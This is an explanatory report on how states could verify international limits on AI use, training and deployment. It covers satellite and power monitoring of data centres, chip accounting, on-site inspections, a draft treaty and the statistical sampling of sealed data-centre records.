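# Verifying international restrictions on AI uses and on AI development

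## What verification has to show, and three kinds of rule on AI

International restrictions on AI fall into two broad groups. Some would forbid states from using AI for certain purposes, such as choosing whom to attack or watching a whole population. Others would limit how anyone builds or runs AI models, whatever the purpose. Both need verification, meaning any process states use to judge whether another state is keeping an agreement. The inspecting state may rely on satellites, intercepts and other monitoring that needs no consent from the state it observes, which diplomats call national technical means. It may also rely on visits, instruments and reports that the inspected state has agreed to. How much it can learn depends heavily on the kind of rule, partly because of how AI models work and partly because of problems that arms control had long before AI.

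A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, both lawful and banned. Developers train one by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a far smaller scale, that adapts a finished model to a task such as reading aerial photographs. Inference is running the model to get an output, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. The weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run or fine-tune the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Nothing in the file limits what the model is used for, so a model that summarises medical records can also summarise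 intercepted phone calls.

### What verification is for

Verification has to catch a violation while there is still time to respond. This requirement is part of the definition of nuclear safeguards. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) describes the core purpose of the International Atomic Energy Agency as the timely detection of any diversion of nuclear material in quantities that matter for weapons. Inspectors who discover a diversion only after the bomb exists have failed, even if their finding is accurate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same standard to AI. If monitors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has finished the model and copied it, the detection comes too late to warn other states.

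The prospect of detection also deters cheating. A government considering a violation weighs the gain against the chance and consequences of being caught, so monitors need to catch only enough violations to make the risk outweigh the gain.

Verification also helps the state that keeps its word. Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing tend to plan for the worst, so a government that complies has reason to want a way to prove it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so an earthquake could bring a country under suspicion. A visit to the site might clear it, but would also give the inspectors a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, the United States asked for seven, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover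 underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Panda likewise considers domestic and international politics a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than the limits of the available instruments.

Nuclear verification has two traditions, and Panda complains that writers on AI conflate them. Under safeguards, an international agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, the parties to a treaty check each other, by methods ranging from the very intrusive inspections of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the remote sensors of the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. A rule about companies' training runs is closer to safeguards, while a rule about how an army picks its targets belongs to arms control and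 would mostly have to be checked at military sites.

### Three sample clauses

What an inspecting state must find out depends on the wording of the rule. These three clauses are invented illustrations and come from no actual treaty:

- Use clause: No party shall use an AI model to select people for attack without a human decision on each person, or to monitor a population without individual suspicion.
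- Training clause: No party shall carry out, or allow on its territory, any unapproved training run of more than 10^26 operations.
- Deployment clause: Each party shall ensure that only registered models run in large data centres on its territory.

The use clause is a use rule, so it applies regardless of who built the model or how large it is. It covers more than autonomous weapons in the usual sense. If software produces a list of people and pilots bomb them without anyone having judged each name, the state has broken the clause, even though a human released every bomb. The violation is the absence of a human decision or, in the surveillance half of the clause, the absence of a suspicion, so even a perfect photograph of the computer would not show it.

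The training clause sets a limit of 10^26 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. About 29,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and spending 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work, would reach the limit in 100 days. A violation therefore takes a lot of computing over a long period, and the inspecting state need not ask what the model is for. Ignoring the model's purpose is also the clause's weakness. Daley notes that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a run below the limit may come to produce what the drafters meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities from extra computation at inference, with no new training run. And a developer might spread one run over several firms or countries, in which case the inspecting state would have to add up the computation used by each.

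The deployment clause requires every model running in a large data centre to be on the register. A violation can continue for some time, so an inspector who arrives a week after it begins may still find an unregistered model running. Drafters would have to define a large data centre and decide how much fine-tuning turns a registered model into a different one.

Training and deployment rules together make up development limits, and they do not replace a use rule. A state could follow both and still use AI in a prohibited way, whether with a registered model in a large data centre or a small one on its army's own machines. It could also break the development limits without breaking the use rule, by training a very large unapproved model and using it only for weather forecasts.

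### Why states refuse access

States could settle many doubts about their compliance by giving inspectors open access, but they mostly refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. An arms control deal has to let the inspecting state see enough to be confident that it would notice cheating, but not so much that it gains a serious military advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If no level of access meets both requirements, no deal is possible, even if both governments would be better off with one.

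They set the argument out as a bargaining model. One state may try to arm in secret, and the other may answer with an arms race or a war. In each period the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. While it has not succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding an arms race or war, and is the most a cheater could lose. G is the cheater's gain from finished weapons, relative to what it would get after the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, which includes λ because a finished weapon reveals the cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

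In a made-up example without discounting, λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 20 and S is 4. The temptation is then 0.1 × 20 − 1, or 1. If satellites and spies detect the effort 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.58, which is less than the temptation, so the state cheats. At 30 per cent the loss is 1.48, and the state complies. Inspections can raise the detection rate from 5 to 30 per cent. But they also shift the expected outcome of a war in the inspecting state's favour, and past some point that state does better by abandoning the deal and using what it has learned.

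Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, so a state that keeps the deal never appears to violate it. In practice, false alarms were a real problem for nuclear test bans, because earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. They could also be a problem for AI agreements if lawful secret work in a data centre were mistaken for a violation.

Coe and Vaynman argue that after the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would exploit them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, not because it had something to hide. As a result, the inspections never reassured anyone that the weapons programmes had ended, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Limits on battleships between the world wars fared better because governments could check them by espionage, without needing inspectors.

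Some writers think that cryptography can loosen the trade-off. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and share only the result, while the other party can still confirm that the correct program ran on the correct data. The United States and China could then verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Daley partly agrees, but objects that a long series of narrow results can still reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially to an analyst who combines it with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. He adds that a state must also fear what its rivals will infer from the stored data with later AI systems. That fear leads states to restrict the data, which leaves more doubt and prompts demands for more access.

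The technique also works only for facts that a program can check. If the records are complete, a program can determine whether a recorded run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not whether an officer truly considered each person on a target list, at least not from anything the chips record.

### Telling military from civilian AI

The trade-off is mild for some technologies and severe for others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute much of the variation to two properties of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both military and civilian applications. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how extensively armed forces and the civilian economy have built the technology into their other activities, which determines how much inspectors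 would see that is unrelated to what they are verifying.

Daley borrows their contrast between missiles and biology. Missile silos are large, immobile and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley attributes this both to negotiators' disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls and to the physical nature of the technology, which made those disputes harder to settle.

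When a technology is found everywhere and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, Vaynman and Volpe say it falls in a dead zone, where states have hardly ever reached agreements. They expect military AI to fall there too, because any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the software, and governments would refuse to open software on which so many other systems depend. Daley considers the hardware behind the largest training runs instead of the code, and places it somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. Thousands of chips, with their power supply and cooling, make up an industrial plant that others can find, but the same plant may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes all at once.

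This largely explains why the sample clauses differ. The training clause sets the same limit for military and civilian work, so nobody has to tell them apart. Low distinguishability does little harm there, although integration still makes every inspection delicate. Compliance with the use clause depends on the kind of work being done. Telling military from civilian work would not be enough, because an army may lawfully use a model to find targets as long as a human decides on each person. The inspecting state has to distinguish permitted from prohibited uses within the most secret part of the other side's work.

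Vaynman and Volpe's own conclusion, however, supports use rules. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that states manage behaviour and leave capabilities alone, which means watching the effects of what rivals do instead of what they build or own. They concede that other states can then respond only after the damage. AI adds a further difficulty, because the effect of an act may reveal little about how anyone chose it. A satellite photograph of a bombed house, for example, does not show how the occupant was put on a target list.

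### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The closest thing to an international rule on AI use now under discussion concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they ended a review conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law covers such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference did agree that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States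 will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.

Løvold (2026), who criticises the outcome, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The dispute was over whether to negotiate rules at all, a question that comes well before how to verify them.

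The major powers have not got even that far on limits to training. Daley discusses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, and he assumes that both governments would want one. Under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, states are to report on their own measures. No agreement known to be in force lets one state verify another's compliance with a rule on how general-purpose models are used, or with a limit on training or deploying them.

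## Finding large AI training from outside: power, chips and inspections

A government checking compliance with the sample training clause today would have no right to visit anyone's data centre, but it could still learn a good deal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by the consent they need. Remote sensing, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence can be used without the suspected state's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its permission. Chips that disclose their location or report forbidden uses need an agreement on how manufacturers design the hardware.

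Most of these methods look for equipment, because a large training run requires a lot of it. How much there is to find depends on the cap.

### How much equipment a run needs

To finish a run of C operations in time T, a developer needs N chips:

N = C / (r × u × T)

Here r is the peak speed of one chip and u is the share of that speed it achieves on useful work. As in the earlier calculation for the training clause, r is 10^15 operations a second and u is 40 per cent. At those values, one chip completes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so a run at the clause's limit of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, the total is 45 megawatts. A run of 10^24 operations takes only about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts.

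The assumed speed is about that of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit of computing power. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a record of one Chinese site by the research group Epoch AI, equates 81,000 H100s with 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^15 each. That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers. The speed is about half with the 16-bit numbers more usual in training, so a developer who managed to train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many chips.

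The power figure varies more, because it depends heavily on whose chips the violator has. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts a chip. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate each of Nvidia's newer chips at about 2.5 H100s, so the 10^26 run would take about 13,000 of them and 18 megawatts. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Its Horinger data center uses 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and at that rate the same run would take about 67 megawatts. A reasonable middle figure is 45 megawatts.

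A patient developer can also manage with less. With 10,000 H100s instead of 32,000, the run would take about 290 days.

### What satellites and power records show

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, without visiting the site in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The analysts excluded other buildings on the campus that looked nearly identical but had far fewer cooling towers, because these were unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

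Epoch AI then looked for signs that the four buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. By August 2026 three buildings were in operation. Epoch AI also lowered its capacity estimate to 170 megawatts to reflect a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the district were occupied.

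Satellite images cannot show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were roughly 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

That is a wide range, but it hardly matters for the training clause. If all the chips could work on one run at the same 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or in 20 to 80 days across the interval. In every case an inspecting state would know that the site could break the clause and needed watching, but not whether it had done so. A moving fan shows only that something is producing heat; the chips might be training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need evidence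 from inside the data centre to tell which.

Horinger was also easy to find, because construction began with an official ceremony and the local government announced later stages. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite imagery and its own earlier research. Its staff told TechSpot, a technology news site, that some American data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and that cooling-based estimates can be off by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A treaty body would need a method of analysis that both sides had accepted in advance.

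Whether satellites can find an unannounced site depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

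The 10-megawatt line comes mainly from one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish the lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. They think that if a state tried, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice.

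Power records offer a partly independent check. A 45-megawatt training run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity over 90 days. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the computation from the energy used, with grid data obtained by espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid, much as economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption. An AI data centre draws a high and nearly constant load day and night, but so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts. A suspicious load can therefore help locate sites to examine by satellite, but it cannot establish that a site is an AI data centre or that a training run is under way there.

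### Purchases, money and informants

Equipment purchases can reveal a data centre before it starts running. Customs records may show a surge of AI chips into a region whose declared sites don't need them, and banks can flag large payments to chip suppliers. Governments already make similar checks on other goods. For instance, the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks, before and after shipment, that buyers of American defence goods are who they claim to be and use the goods as agreed.

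Such evidence shows that a buyer acquired the means for a large run, often long before the run begins. Customs records miss anything that doesn't cross a border, such as chips that a state makes and installs at home. They also miss rented computing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

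Informants can reveal things that instruments cannot detect, including the purpose of a training run. Governments can encourage them with protection and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one case it awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers who had exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. In arms control, the record is mixed. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Both programmes had been under way for years before they were exposed, whereas a training run can be over in three months.

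### Counting chips from factory to data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because a data centre can be anywhere but advanced chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligent AI.

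In chip accounting, inspectors record each chip's identifier when it leaves the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a registered data centre. They then record every transfer and every scrapped chip. If they find fewer chips than the factory produced, some are missing. They can also check the factory's reported output against its floor area, number of lithography machines and supply of components, which all limit how many chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply.

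The difficulty is locating chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace to owners, it attributed 1.1 million to China. They expect that further work could trace many more and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were comparable to H100s, they would be enough for thirty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Even a 99 per cent complete inventory would miss 200,000 chips, enough for six such runs or more than six hundred runs of 10^24 operations.

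Most of the untraced chips probably belong to small firms doing ordinary business, and these figures do not mean that anyone has a million chips hidden in one place. But an inspecting state could not rule out a violation from the totals alone.

Future chips could make the counting easier by confirming their own location. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes how a chip would answer signals from several servers, which time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, but a capable state might extract the key and have another device answer in the chip's place. MIRI considers present chips too poorly protected against that. Chips could also report certain activities. Nvidia has already sold graphics chips that detected when their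 owners were mining a cryptocurrency. But Wasil and colleagues note that the millions of chips already in circulation have no such features, so a treaty would have to provide for refitting them, or its parties would have to wait for them to wear out.

### Inspectors on site

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, compare their identifiers with the declared list and look for tampering. Seals and cameras can then show whether anyone moves the chips between visits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing another nuclear practice and checking the building against its design plans to look for hidden rooms. These inspections could begin with existing technology. They provide strong evidence that a declaration is correct for the inspected site, but little evidence about sites that the state left out.

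To find omissions, inspectors need the right to visit sites without an invitation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request an inspection of another member at very short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. AI inspectors would have to choose sites carefully because there are so many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, one team would need between 19 and 74 years to visit every large data centre once. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts would take centuries. Even after inspections begin, inspectors would therefore need satellite images, purchase records and informants to decide where to go.

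Inspectors might learn more by visiting AI developers, where they could read code, examine training records and interview staff to find out what a run was for. These visits also expose the most commercial and military secrets, which creates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state can also withdraw its consent to inspections. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and six months later suspended its participation in the treaty over Western support for Ukraine.

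### A stricter cap is harder to see

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a firm cap on training, and the strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the most permissive. The table applies the arithmetic above to that range, assuming a 90-day run on H100-class chips.

| Cap (operations) | Chips | Power | What there is to see |
|---|---|---|---|
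| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | More than twice Horinger's present power use |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Cooling towers, well above the 10 MW line |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Cooling equipment like that of other commercial buildings |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | A few containers, or part of an ordinary building |

With Nvidia's newer chips, the number in the bottom row falls to about 130. Those chips would fill two racks, each a little over two metres tall and covering half a square metre of floor.

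A low cap also makes large declared sites harder to check from outside. Horinger could complete 10^24 operations in less than nine hours. Its fans would be running anyway, and its power use need not change noticeably. The lower the cap, the more an inspecting state must rely on chip records, informants and access to the site. This is a problem for those who most fear advanced AI, since they tend to want the lowest caps.

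### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) accept that difficulty and design a treaty around it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, believe superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction, and want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the limit in the sample clause, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

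The treaty text, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also bans further training of a finished model beyond 10^23 operations. Before a run in the monitored range, a state would have to give a new international agency the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the state could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline. During training, the agency could demand copies of the model and order a pause. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study.

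Satellites alone could not enforce a 10^24 cap, so the draft relies on controlling the chips. States would locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The limit of 16 makes sense because a cluster of that size, at 40 per cent utilisation, would take almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, although it would reach the monitored range in 18 days. A violator would have to combine 20 such clusters to finish a banned run in 90 days.

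Finding the clusters is the hard part. A cluster of sixteen chips has no distinctive cooling or power supply, so the coalition would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each of the two leading powers would assume the other was holding chips back. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for clusters the step most likely to fail as the cap falls. Once a chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can keep watching it or, as a last resort, cut its power. Those measures work as well for a low cap as for a high one, but only on chips that have been found.

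The draft is therefore a more plausible way to control new chips than to recover every old one. It would also require far more access than any state has granted for AI. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist and proposes to build up to it in stages.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Even with a perfect chip count, better algorithms would erode the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 now. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but after about a year and a half they would be looking for runs that use less than 10 megawatts. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut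 the computation needed by a factor of seven.

The MIRI draft answers this by restricting research into better training methods. Its authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But heat and customs records don't reveal new ideas, and inspectors could not check the research rule by counting, as they can the training rule it is meant to protect. The authors also expect that AI may automate AI research, in which case monitoring researchers would reveal less because the work would require fewer of them.

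Developers could also divide a training run among many sites. Seven data centres with 5,000 chips each could together complete 10^26 operations in about 80 days, and each would use only 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a main reason to track chips, because dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. More sites require more buildings, staff and suppliers, any of which might reveal the run, but each site attracts less attention. If the sites are in several countries, even an agreement between the United States and China would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services, as Daley notes. Inspectors might detect or limit the heavy traffic between sites, but only at sites they know about.

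### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg object to AI arms control altogether. They argue that China favours it because China is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and officials would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They see the same pattern in German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also consider AI unsuited to verification by counting, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory".

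The example of the legal brief is a good argument against using inventories to enforce a use rule, but not against using them to enforce a cap on training, since a run of 10^26 operations requires thousands of chips. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time and the other inputs to AI cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want strict export controls on AI hardware, including chips already in circulation. To enforce those controls, the United States would have to know who has the chips, which is most of what a treaty's inspectors would need to know.

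Their evidence on smuggling is more damaging. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. If chips can be smuggled past American export controls, they could also be missing from a treaty's records. A treaty would give inspectors access that export officials lack, but only if China granted it and kept granting it.

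Verification normally starts from the expectation that a rival will cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state that wants to cheat complies if exposure is likely enough. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the chance of exposure differs between open and closed societies. American employees can talk to journalists and sue their employers, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a much greater risk. China would therefore probably learn more from informants than the United States would. Satellites offset some of that advantage for a 10^26 cap, but almost none of it for a 10^24 cap.

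Dodge and Hochberg write that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act. Better monitoring would not have helped. Scher and colleagues envisage diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by other ways to disrupt a forbidden project, and these take time to organise. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first AI building, which is long enough for a rival to object. Once running, such a site could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in about five weeks and a cap of 10^24 within a working day.

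## Checking what runs inside a declared data centre

An inspecting state that has found a data centre still has to learn what the chips inside are computing, and most of the evidence is secret. A model's weights, the code that trained it and the messages its users send would all be valuable to a rival. Several research groups have therefore designed checks that keep these records hidden from the inspectors. Computers that both sides trust repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the work and report whether the results match the operator's declaration.

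### Sealing the records and repeating a sample

These checks rely on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of a record without revealing its content, and the inspectors will notice if the operator later alters the record. The technique works for any log, including one aboard a weapon.

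Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose sealing everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. With the recomputation that other proposals add, the procedure has five steps:

1. The operator declares what the chips are doing, for example answering customers' questions with a particular registered model.
2. Network taps, which are devices attached to every data cable between the chips and the outside world, compute hashes of the traffic. The inspecting state gets the hashes and the operator keeps the traffic.
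3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to a closed facility, where computers confirm that the data match the hashes.
5. The computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. Only a short result leaves the facility, such as "pass" or "fail".

The inspectors must choose which records to check after the operator has sealed them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider a scheme that reduces storage by keeping only records whose hashes fall within an agreed range. An operator with something to hide could make tiny changes to an image until its hash fell outside the range, which would keep the record out of the sample. If the inspectors instead choose at random after the records are sealed, they may pick any record, so the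 operator risks being caught if it falsifies even one.

The taps also have to record all data entering or leaving the data centre. A hidden cable or radio link would let data bypass them, so inspectors would need to search the building and then monitor it with cameras. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator has to disclose the keys inside the closed facility. Since a tap could be a spying device, both sides would have to agree on its design and take apart a random sample of the taps to check for added parts.

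In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the closed facility a neutral data centre. Both sides guard it, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. It could stand in a third country and have no internet connection, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory if someone attacked it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting state supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected state controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

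Nobody has built such a facility. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Inspectors would like to use the same type of chip as the operator, because results depend on the hardware, but a chip designed in the inspected state might contain a hidden function that falsifies the comparison. They could instead emulate the chip in software on machines they trust, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip.

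The same model can give different answers to the same question, even on identical chips. One reason is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which produces tiny differences that can eventually change a word in the answer.

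Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation in inference and a remedy for each. Operators can record the random numbers they used, rerun whole batches of queries together, and calculate with whole numbers, which need no rounding when added. Without these remedies, inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes cheating easier to hide.

### How many records to check

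Suppose a share p of the records contains a violation. One randomly chosen record is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Violation | Records checked | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training in 5% of records | 100 | 99.4% |
| One banned query in every 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
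| A single banned query in a million | 10,000 | 1% |

The size of the data centre hardly affects how many records inspectors need to sample when violations are a fixed share of the total. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that makes up 5 per cent of the records, they need 59 samples, whether there are a hundred thousand records or a billion. If the violation is one query in 10,000, they need about 30,000 samples. To find a single query among a million with the same confidence, they would have to check 950,000 records, which is nearly the same as repeating all of the data centre's work.

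Sampling the records of a declared data centre can work even for strict training rules. A run of 10^24 operations would occupy Horinger for less than nine hours, or about 0.1 per cent of a year. A hundred samples from a year's records would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding such a run, while 3,000 samples would have a 95 per cent chance. Checking a 10^24 cap therefore takes more samples than checking a higher one, but the samples are still a tiny part of the records.

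The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they sample. If they recognise only half, p falls by half. The chance of catching the banned training in the first row then drops from 99.4 to 92 per cent, and the chance of catching violations that make up one query in 10,000 drops from 63 to 39 per cent. If the comparison also wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, 10,000 samples would produce about ten false alarms and, in the second row, an average of one real violation. The inspecting state would have to investigate all of these before accusing anyone, and each investigation would require more access to secrets.

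### Training transcripts

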